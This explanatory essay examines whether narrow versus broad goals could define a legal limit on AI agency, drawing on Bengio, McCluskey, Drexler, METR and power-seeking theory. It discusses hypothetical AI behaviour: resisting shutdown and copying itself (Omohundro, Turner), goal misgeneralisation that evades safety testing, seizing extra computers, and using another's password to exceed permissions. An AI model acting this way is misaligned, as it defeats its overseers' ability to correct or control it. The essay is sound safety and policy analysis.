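# Narrow and broad goals in AI systems: can the difference serve as a legal limit on agency?

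## The proposal to restrict AI systems by the scope of their goals

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as driving a passenger to an address or repairing a fault in a program. Agency is the degree to which a system does this. Some researchers think agency is the main reason people might one day lose control of advanced AI, and since 2023 some people have suggested that governments should restrict it by law. A more selective proposal would restrict systems according to the scope of their goals. A goal's scope is the period of time and the part of the world in which it ranks outcomes as better or worse. The proposal would restrict systems with broad goals, which concern outcomes far in the future, across much of the world, or both, and leave unrestricted those whose goals concern only a limited period and a limited part of the world, called narrow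 goals.

The selective version addresses a practical difficulty with a ban on all "agentic" AI, which is deciding which systems the ban covers. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to the available actions, choosing among them, planning over time, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has next to none of these. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has several. A driverless taxi needs a good deal of autonomy, because the passenger cannot specify every action on the route and there is no time to consult a human before a split-second swerve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict the structure of proteins usually do not count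 as agents, because they only predict and categorise. A legislator could set the threshold almost anywhere on this scale, and a low one would cover household appliances.

### How the proposal arose

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, made the suggestion in two posts on his website. In *AI Scientists* (7 May 2023), he argued that an AI system could be immensely useful without acting in the world, for instance by proposing scientific theories and leaving the rest to people. He wrote that this would suggest "a policy banning powerful autonomous AI systems that can act in the ..." unless someone proves them safe. Two weeks later, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he wrote that a ban on systems with autonomy and agency, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4" (then OpenAI's leading language model), would be a good start and would require both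 national regulation and international agreements.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #6* reported this as a proposed ban on AI agents and pointed out how far it departed from existing practice, since AI systems were already driving some vehicles, trading stocks, piloting military drones and browsing the web. Bengio's own wording was more limited than the headline, because it applied to "powerful" systems and exempted those proven safe. But he did not define how powerful a system had to be or what would count as proof of safety. The word "autonomous" also has the same problem as "agentic", because both are matters of degree.

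Bengio himself revised which activities he counted as safe. An *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* on the web forum LessWrong preserves the post's earlier text, in which answering questions was among the safe activities. In the revised text on his website, he labels the network that answers questions "AI Agent", because a person can ask it how to reach some goal and then act on its output. The same reply also objected that a system without agency could still do a lot of harm in the hands of people with poor ethics. The Center for AI Safety made a similar point about propaganda and weapons. Limiting the scope of a system's goals would not remove that danger either, since the harmful goal belongs to the user.

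Bengio still holds the concern behind the proposal. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he links better reasoning and planning in AI systems to more frequent observations of deception and self-preservation.

### McCluskey's reply

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, welcomed the suggestion in *How to Slow AI Development* (6 June 2023). He thought a clear guideline aimed at agency would slow the development of dangerous AI in a much more desirable way than the alternatives. However, Bengio seemed to admit that he could not yet make such a guideline clear.

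McCluskey therefore began with the easier question of what an all-knowing standards authority would want to limit. He used the informal word "agentiness" for the property that worried Bengio, and identified the difference between narrow and broad goals as the key factor. His example was an AI translator, whose goal can be limited to translating its current text. That goal doesn't include how well it translates next month's texts, so the system has no reason to get better at translating them.

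The other translator, whose goal covers all the translations it will ever make, would have a use for more example texts, more computing power and protection against replacement by a rival product. In ordinary use, the two systems might produce the same translation of a letter, so a regulator who read only that translation could not tell them apart.

A goal's time horizon does not by itself determine how risky a system is. McCluskey did not want a specialised system that predicts bond prices ten years ahead to count as riskier than one whose only goal is to maximise a company's profits in the current quarter. The bond predictor's task concerns a distant date but only a tiny part of the world. A company's quarterly profit depends on customers, staff, competitors and regulators, and a capable system could try to influence all of them before the quarter ended.

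McCluskey also thought that banning all agents would be drastic overkill, and wanted to allow myopic ones, which choose actions without regard to consequences beyond a short period. But he saw "no easy way" to keep the distinction between short-term and long-term goals simple to state, chiefly because memory carried from one output to the next makes it hard to tell whether longer-term goals are developing. He did not find a solution in the work of Eric Drexler, a researcher whose approach would deliver superintelligence without giving AI systems much agency. As McCluskey read him, Drexler was also pessimistic about finding a clear line between systems with excessive agency and safe ones.

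### Training, reward and goals

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable values to turn an input, such as a sentence in French, into an output, such as a sentence in English. During training, a developer's software adjusts those values until the outputs score well on some measure. Inference is the later use of the finished model on new inputs, normally with the values fixed. McCluskey regarded simple systems of this type as the easy case for drawing a line between narrow and broad goals, because at inference they apply the abilities they already have to produce an immediate output, which is a narrow, short-term goal.

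Reinforcement learning trains systems that act. The system takes an action, its environment changes, and a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward before starting again from zero, such as one game of chess or one attempt at a programming task.

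Developers commonly make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With the discount factor written as γ and the reward at step *t* as *r*ₜ, training aims at a high expected value of the sum

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the sum, and one that arrives after fifty steps adds about 0.005. With γ at 0.99, the fifty-step reward adds about 0.61. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor and the length of the episode are settings in the developer's code, so an inspector with access to it could read them, which makes them a tempting basis for a rule.

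Episode length and discounting describe the training, however, and a trained system may pursue something other than the reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system behaves as its developers intended throughout training and safety testing, but it has learned a different goal, and the difference appears only once the system is in use. A developer could therefore truthfully report short episodes and heavy discounting without knowing the scope of the goal the system learned.

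Goals can also be divided into final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, or subgoals, which it pursues because they help with another goal. Bengio's example in *AI Scientists* was an agent with the goal of curing cancer, which might form the subgoal of disrupting the molecular pathway that lets cancer cells escape the immune system. That subgoal is unobjectionable, but he expected the agent to form subgoals of avoiding being switched off as well, because it can't cure cancer if it is off. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly supply the final goal, as when a passenger names a destination or an engineer names a task. The system is free to form its own subgoals and plans for reaching that goal. A proposal to limit goal scope rests on the hope that a narrow final goal gives a system little use for dangerous subgoals.

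### Three pillars of agency

The 2023 posts treated agency more or less as a single property that a system has or lacks. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divided it into three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree, drawing on earlier frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

Affordances are the actions open to a system and the means to carry them out. Intelligence, in the paper's sense, covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning. The paper's extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. An AI system inside a sealed computer environment still has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it, and an internet connection adds many more.

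Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment. Bengio and colleagues say that a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program meets this criterion because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that only learns to match the probabilities in its data does not, but it acquires a preference if its developer tells it to give one class twice the weight of another. On this account, a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goal of its own, but further training on instructions and human ratings typically gives it one. A user can also get goal-directed behaviour from a model without this training by using a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its outputs and lets it use tools. Auto-GPT was an early example, and Bengio cited it in 2023 as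 proof that language models with little agency could become goal-driven systems.

One commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought that the paper still drew too sharp a boundary. The commenter argued that anyone could train a model to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess-playing agent if its outputs were called "moves" instead of "classifications", though the model itself would be unchanged. The objection is a good one, and the paper's remarks on scaffolds partly concede it. A regulator would therefore need to inspect more than the model, because the software around it and how someone uses its outputs also determine whether there is an agent to regulate.

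According to the paper, an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers it describes, so eliminating any one of them would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. This claim is based on the definition of agency, not on experiments, and the authors don't rely on it alone in their own design. Their non-agentic system, Scientist AI, restricts two pillars for redundancy because agency comes in degrees. They also warn that agents with narrow intelligence still pose some risk and might collude with one another.

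Goal scope is part of the pillar of goal-directedness. A system meets the criterion of preference if it ranks outcomes at all, while goal scope concerns which outcomes it ranks, over what period and across how much of the world. McCluskey's translator is goal-directed under the 2025 definition because it prefers a correct translation of the current text to a wrong one. Narrowing a system's goal therefore reduces goal-directedness without removing it, so the claim that removing one pillar suffices does not apply. Bengio and colleagues do list a similar restriction, a short planning horizon, among the ways to reduce an agent's ability to make dangerous plans. But how much a narrower goal alone improves safety needs a separate argument.

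### What a legal line needs

To turn goal scope into law, legislators would need a definition, a test and a reason.

Developers must be able to tell from the definition which systems the rule covers, ideally before the expensive part of the work begins. McCluskey wanted this decision to be fairly cheap and available at the start of training. He doubted that anyone could write standards that would make it completely clear to developers whether they had to comply, and he expected unpleasant disputes once billions of dollars depended on the answer.

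An outsider needs a test to check the developer's claim. McCluskey raised the possibility of using a language model as the examiner. He also looked at *Discovering Agents*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind on how to distinguish agents from non-agents. He admired it but found it of little direct use for checking compliance, since it seemed to require costly experiments on fully trained systems. Its method also doesn't distinguish narrow goals from broad ones, since it could classify both a myopic translator and a system with plans for the next decade as agents.

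Limits on computing power are a strong alternative to limits on goal scope. McCluskey noted that most serious suggestions for slowing AI would cap the computing power used in training. Such rules are simple and might bind only the few companies with the largest budgets. He supported modest caps as little more than a band-aid, but warned against relying on what is easy to measure instead of what best describes the risk. Goal scope is hard to measure, so the case for putting it into law depends on showing that broad goals make a system more dangerous than narrow ones.

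## What makes a goal narrow or broad

Anyone who claims that broad goals are more dangerous than narrow ones must first say which goals are broad. The words "long-term" and "wide-ranging" are not enough to identify them, because a goal can be one without being the other, and people also use both words to describe a system's abilities and permissions.

### A goal as a ranking of possible histories

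One useful definition treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories of the world, in which many histories are tied. A history is everything that happens, everywhere, from the moment a system starts running. A translator's goal, for example, might rank every history in which the translator gets the current letter right above every history in which it gets the letter wrong. Two histories with the same translation are then tied, even if a war breaks out a week later in only one of them.

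Ranking whole histories, and not just end results, allows goals to be about conduct. For example, a system with the goal of never lying to its user ranks histories by whether it lies in them, and the final state of the world might contain no evidence of whether it did.

Decision theorists often replace the ranking with numbers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. The theorem does not restrict which outcomes get high numbers. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system that does nothing meets the conditions. So does a system that values all outcomes equally, or one that acts only once and so cannot be inconsistent. A system can therefore be rational in this technical sense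 and give no weight to anything beyond its current task.

The definition is so permissive that even a motion-sensitive light switch has a goal. Almost any behaviour is the best way to satisfy some ranking, because one can always rank highest the histories in which the system does exactly what it did. The definition therefore clarifies what people mean when they call a goal narrow, but an inspector cannot determine from it alone which ranking a particular system has.

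The scope of the goal is determined by how far into the future differences between histories affect the ranking, which parts of the world affect it, whether there is a point at which nothing more can be gained, and whether the goal carries over from one task to the next.

The answer to the question about time is the goal horizon, the earliest time *T* such that any two histories that are identical up to *T* have the same place in the ranking. For the translator, *T* is the moment the output appears. For a goal of keeping a forest standing for a century, *T* is a hundred years away. A goal of keeping it standing forever has no such *T*.

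Goals with a discount factor γ have no exact *T* either, because the weight on later rewards shrinks but never reaches zero. A regulator would have to pick a cut-off, such as the point beyond which all rewards together carry less than 1 percent of the total weight. If the possible reward is the same at every step, the share of the weight at or beyond step *n* is γⁿ, so the cut-off comes after 44 steps when γ is 0.9 and after 459 steps when γ is 0.99. A step might last a second or a month, so the discount factor means little unless the developer also states the step length.

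A goal's breadth is the range of things in the world that it is about, such as one text, one bank account or the air over a city. If two possible histories of the world are the same in regard to all of those things, they satisfy the goal equally well. How broad a goal is depends on how one divides the world into parts, and a legislator would have to choose a division.

A goal's breadth depends only on what the system pursues for its own sake. For the translator, a power cut is bad only if it spoils the translation. Instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with its final goal, may extend much further than the final goal itself. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking in conversation around 1990 that a system with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource it could reach into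 chess-playing machinery.

Minsky's wording also shows why we should ask separately whether a goal can be completed. "Win this game" can be completed, but "play the best possible game" may not be, because more computing power might always find a slightly better move. Drexler mentions the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included maximising the length of its conversations with people. If a system acquired that as its own goal, no conversation would be long enough. Uncertainty can also remove the end point from a goal that seems to have one. A system that maximises the *probability* of having won can keep checking the result and guarding against error, raising its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent and beyond, unless its goal also specifies how much confidence is enough.

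Persistence concerns whether a goal carries over from one task to the next. An AI translator could have a separate goal for each text, or a single lasting goal that covers all its future texts too. One test is whether it would accept a worse translation today in return for better ones next month. With separate goals it never would, however many texts it handles. If it had a single lasting goal, it would do so whenever the exchange was favourable, so its goal horizon would extend at least to next month.

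Whether a system keeps a goal over time is separate from whether it keeps memories. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish several things that can outlast a step or a session, including the context of a conversation, a record from which a task can resume, a learned skill and lasting authority to act. A translator may remember that a client likes British spelling without having any goal about that client's future letters. A scaffold can also insert the same instruction at the start of every run, so that a model with no memory pursues the same long-term project each time.

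### Six cases

The table applies the four questions to six systems. It assumes that each system really has the goal described, which a regulator could not take for granted.

| System | Goal horizon | Breadth | Can the goal be complete? | Does it persist across tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator of the current text | Until the output appears | One text | Yes, with a correct translation | No |
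| Chess program | End of the game | One board | Yes, with a win | No |
| Forecaster of a bond price in ten years | Delivery of the forecast, or ten years if the forecast has to come true | One price | Yes | No |
| Maximiser of this quarter's profit | Three months at most | Everything the company earns and spends | No, more is always better | No, unless someone renews it |
| Inbox assistant with standing instructions | As long as the instructions stand | One person's correspondence | For each message, but not as a whole | Yes |
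| Agent told to keep a server running | None, unless the instruction names an end date | One server and its service | No | Yes, as a single task without an end |

A law that restricted every system concerned with anything more than a year ahead would cover the bond forecaster but not the profit maximiser. In the simplest version, the forecaster's goal is only to give the best estimate that today's evidence supports. The price it estimates is ten years away, but its goal horizon is the moment it delivers the estimate, because nothing that happens later can change how well the estimate fits today's evidence. A rule based on the dates mentioned in a task would therefore restrict systems according to the subject of the task rather than the goal.

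A developer could instead give the system the goal that its forecast should turn out to be right. The goal horizon would then be ten years, but the goal would still concern one price on one day, and it would be complete if the forecast matched the actual price. The profit maximiser has a goal horizon of only three months, but its goal covers the whole business and is never complete. Ranking the two systems by goal horizon alone would make the forecaster look forty times broader.

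Counting the numbers in an objective does not show how broad it is. Profit is a single number, like a bond price, but it is everything the company receives minus everything it spends, so a change almost anywhere in the business can raise it. A bond price also sums up the decisions of many people, and a forecaster whose goal is to be proved right could, with enough money to trade, push the price towards its own forecast. A developer who wants a narrow forecaster would do better to train it on past prices, which it cannot influence, and to ask it only for an estimate.

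The inbox assistant and the server agent are harder to classify. An instruction such as "answer invitations politely and keep my Fridays free" concerns only one person's affairs, but it stays in force for months and affects other people's calendars. Small changes in wording can widen it a great deal. If the owner adds "and bring in more clients", the goal extends to people who have never written to the owner.

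The server agent's goal concerns very little of the world but has no end date. An outage in five years counts against it just as one tonight does. Its owner could make the goal much narrower by adding a date and a budget, for instance by telling the agent to keep the server running until six o'clock on Friday, spend no more than $50, and then stop.

The four answers can conflict, so a law would need a rule for combining them. If a long time horizon is enough to make a goal broad, the law covers the server agent and possibly a lot of routine maintenance software. If the law also requires the goal to cover a wide range of things, it misses an agent with a permanent goal about one machine, even though that agent has a lasting reason to prevent anyone from turning the machine off.

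### Bounded services and large-scale goals

Drexler's report draws the same boundary from a developer's perspective. In it, he describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a book, proving a theorem or designing a component, rather than one all-purpose agent. He argued that optimising a system more strongly tends to make it less dangerous when the objective is "bounded in space, time, and scope" and also penalises resource use and side effects, although researchers had often assumed that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous.

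If an objective is bounded, distant and long-delayed effects add nothing to the system's score, so optimisation does not favour them, though they may still happen by accident. With added penalties, wasted computing time and unnecessary changes to the surroundings lower the score, so stronger optimisation removes them. This argument assumes that the developer can recognise the relevant side effects and penalise them.

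Drexler also separated providing a service from developing the system that provides it. A translation system does not have to seek better ways of translating, because another service has the task of improving it, and that task ends when the improved system is ready. Translation can therefore get better year after year without any individual system having a goal that persists for years.

He claimed that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in this way. The server agent is a somewhat difficult case for this claim. One could replace it with a program that checks every minute whether the server responds, a second that restarts the server when it does not, and a third that tells a person what went wrong. Each program finishes its work and starts afresh, but together they still keep the server running indefinitely.

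Drexler accepted that whole systems can show tendencies that none of their parts plans for. He called these "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and expected AI services collectively to tend towards preserving themselves and acquiring resources, much as an economy does. He did not think this made the collection equivalent to an agent with a will of its own, but he was concerned that problematic agent behaviour could emerge unintentionally. A regulator who inspected each service separately might find only narrow goals and miss a broad one that the services produce together.

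Another approach is to ask how large a goal has to be before influence over the world helps achieve it. Money, access and continued operation help with many goals, but only if the help arrives before the goal horizon and affects something the goal depends on. An agent might, for example, be able to spend 24 working hours gaining control of extra computers that would then save it one hour a day. It would recover those hours after 24 days of use, so the effort is worthwhile if its goal horizon is a year but not if it is a week.

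On this account, the scale of a goal combines its horizon and its breadth. Scale matters most in a system that understands how its behaviour affects the world, considers long plans and chooses among them by their results. The boundary between small and large goals is not sharp, and it may be lower than it first appears. Humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. Individuals made modest gains in influence by improving a tool or settling the next valley, and these gains added up.

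This approach implies that a limit of a fixed number of days, written into law, may remove a slow system's reason to seek influence without removing a faster one's. If a more capable agent could get control of the same computers in three minutes, it would recover the effort on the first day, so even a one-week goal would give it a use for them. Drexler's penalties on resources and side effects would help, since they could make the extra computers not worth taking, however quickly the agent could get them.

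### General ability

A system with very general abilities can still have a narrow goal. Drexler used translation as his example. A first-rate translation system needs knowledge of sport, chemistry, history and human motives, but its only task is to turn one string of text into another. He described a Google model that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) than a model for a single pair, and performed almost as well as the best single-pair models.

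Drexler expected developers to build mostly specialised systems, because unneeded abilities cost money to run and optimisation would exclude them. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path." If that were right, a regulator could be fairly confident that a translation system would only translate, whatever its goal.

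Critics of the report argued that foundation models had made this picture outdated. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on widely varied data and then adapts cheaply to many tasks. As a hypothetical example, if automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would automate one task after another, starting with the most profitable. If a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each later one would cost a thousandth of that. Companies would then build most of their services on a few general models, and a fault in one model could affect every service built on it.

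The critics still expected some specialisation, because a smaller model adapted to a task is cheaper to run. Drexler has since accepted that a single general technology can provide many distinct services.

The criticism removes a safeguard from Drexler's account but does not change the definition of a narrow goal. A general language model that is translating a letter could also draft a plan to take over the client's business. If its goal covers only the letter, such a plan would not serve that goal, but nobody can rely on the model being unable to make one. A system with very narrow abilities can also have a broad goal. For example, a trading program that can only buy and sell shares could have the goal of increasing its owner's wealth for ever.

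### Task length and METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the "time horizon". Despite the similar name, it measures task length, not the goal horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

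To find this number, METR first has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises. The curve has the form

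*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent time horizon, *h* divided by 4^(1/β), is always shorter. With β at 1, for instance, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a three-hour horizon at 80 percent.

The values have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. By then the models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, so the upper values were very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. Corrections also mattered more, and METR (2026) reported that fixing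 one modelling mistake lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. The new figures are second-hand and best taken as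 approximate.

The models did less well on the longer and more open-ended tasks in the update. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even as a measure of ability, the time horizon is easy to misread. METR's human testers start each task with little background, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The success rate also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

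The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Advancing from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

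The figures for ordinary work inside AI companies are far lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, models complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

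None of these values shows how narrow or broad a system's goals are. In METR's measure, a 16-hour figure is the time a human would need. METR warns against reading it as how long an AI agent can act on its own, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Each test also sets a task with a definite end and scores only the result, so a system that wrote the assigned program as a step towards gaining influence next year would score the same as one with no further goal.

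A short time horizon is equally poor evidence of a narrow goal. A system might have a goal concerning the next century and still fail most tasks that take a person five minutes. METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could solve them in parallel. An AI translator with a single goal covering every text it will ever translate could therefore have a task length of minutes and a goal horizon of decades.

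Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *The Horizon Gap* that researchers working on AI agents confuse the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the persistence of information from one step or session to another. The first is a property of the task, the second of the model and the third of the whole system, and each can vary without the others. For example, a model that can take in only a little text at once can still work through a long task if a scaffold summarises the work as it goes. The goal horizon is a fourth property, which none of these three determines.

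Zhu and Cai accept longer time horizons as evidence of "a capability claim, not a general claim of durable autonomy", where autonomy means sustained control in pursuit of a goal. Even durable autonomy would not show whether an agent's goals are narrow or broad, since an agent could work unattended for a month on one bounded task. Task length still matters to a regulator because it helps show how much a system could accomplish if its goals turned out to be broad.

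### Planning ability and authorized scope

Planning ability is the capacity to work out long sequences of actions and predict their consequences. A chess program may examine positions many moves ahead, but only to get a good result in the current game. A system can plan a 30-year railway programme when its goal is only to hand over a good document, and some designs for safer AI rely on short-goal systems of this kind. A system with a very long-term goal may also plan badly and fail to achieve it. Limits on planning and limits on goals both reduce what an agent is likely to attempt, but an inspector would have to check for them in different ways. The inspector could test planning by setting problems, but a system may have a long-term goal that none of those problems reveal.

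Authorized scope consists of the actions, data and systems that someone has permitted an AI system to use. Zhu and Cai treat this delegated authority as independent of persistence and of how directly a system's actions affect the world. They note that an organisation can give broad credentials to a weak model, and that a brief call to another program may affect live systems at a bank or hospital. A system's permissions can also be broader or narrower than its goal. The inbox assistant might have permission to delete all of its owner's messages when its goal is only to file this morning's, while a system with goals for the whole world might run on an isolated computer with permission to do almost nothing.

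Permissions are more practical to use than goals, because an administrator can write them down and software can record what the system did. But a system can exceed its permissions to achieve a narrow goal, for instance by using someone else's password to finish a repair before a deadline. A system with a broad goal may also stay within its permissions as long as that serves the goal.

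## Why broad goals are thought more dangerous than narrow ones

The case for restricting broad goals is that they can give a system a motive to gain power. Power, meaning money, computing capacity, access to other systems and freedom from interference, helps with most goals. Gaining it takes effort now and brings benefits later. A system has no use for benefits that come after the period its goal covers, or that make no difference to anything its goal concerns. If these premises are true, a system with a narrow goal usually has no reason to seize control of anything, even if it could.

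Each premise has critics, and a narrow goal can sometimes give a system a reason to seek power after all.

### Power as a means to other goals

The first premise goes back to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-driven systems would tend to protect and improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his opening example, a robot built to play chess. Omohundro expected that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off and break into other machines to copy itself. It would do this without being programmed to, because it would win fewer games if it were off or short of computing power.

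Bostrom (2012) introduced the usual name for this idea, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

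This paper already contains the exception for narrow goals. When Bostrom introduces self-preservation, he supposes that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future", because only then can the agent's later actions help achieve it. He also notes that an agent with a very high discount rate, which gives later benefits very little weight, might not develop a useful technology because the benefits would come too late to justify the effort. And agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may do better not to put any effort into acquiring more.

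Bostrom is less reassuring about goals that are limited to one place. He argues that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and to build defences around it.

The argument also applies only to systems that can work out that power would help them reach their goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits his version of the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. A program that can only trade shares would not plan to bribe a regulator, even if its goal had no time limit.

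### The theorem on optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to determine mathematically whether power helps with most goals. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and each state carries a reward. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward.

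They defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

where γ is the discount factor, *V*\* is the highest total reward attainable from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E stands for the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

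Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetries in the environment, "most" goals favour the action that keeps more options open. They defined "most" by taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering every way to rearrange those rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is best under at least as many of these arrangements as the alternative is. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it tends to be optimal.

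The discount factor, γ, determines how much of this applies to a short-sighted agent. Suppose every state has a random reward, and an agent can either switch itself off or enter a corridor leading to three rooms, any of which it can then stay in for ever. At γ = 0 only the next state counts, so the agent compares being off with being in the corridor, and each is better half of the time. If the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, which is how the paper treats γ = 1, it compares being off with the best of the three rooms, and being off is better only one time in four.

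Some of the paper's results hold for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, but they require symmetries that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The theorem that applies to many ordinary environments covers only average reward. Turner and colleagues also show that an action that gains power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they don't say how close. A regulator therefore can't use this result to set a safe discount factor. They conjecture but don't prove that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense.

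An action that leads to more power in this technical sense isn't always better, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With random rewards and γ at 1, the action that leads to less power is optimal two thirds of the time, because the other one is often a detour.

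A more basic objection is to counting states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is little evidence of whether real agents would avoid shutdown.

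Dreamland shows that what counts as "most" in the theorem depends on how someone divides the world into states, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random. The theorem is better evidence that a power motive can arise without any human-like instinct for domination than evidence of how often one will arise.

### Whether power is worth pursuing

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that power would be valuable for an agent to have, and the second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Only the second predicts how a system will behave, and it doesn't follow from the first. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail.

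One of his examples is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational for this agent, since either would delay the delivery.

He then asks what to expect from a superintelligent agent if nothing is known about its desires. His model assigns a number to every complete way the world might turn out, drawing each number at random and independently. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. With three or more actions, small biases can appear in which one it chooses. In one of his examples, the chances of choosing the three actions are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

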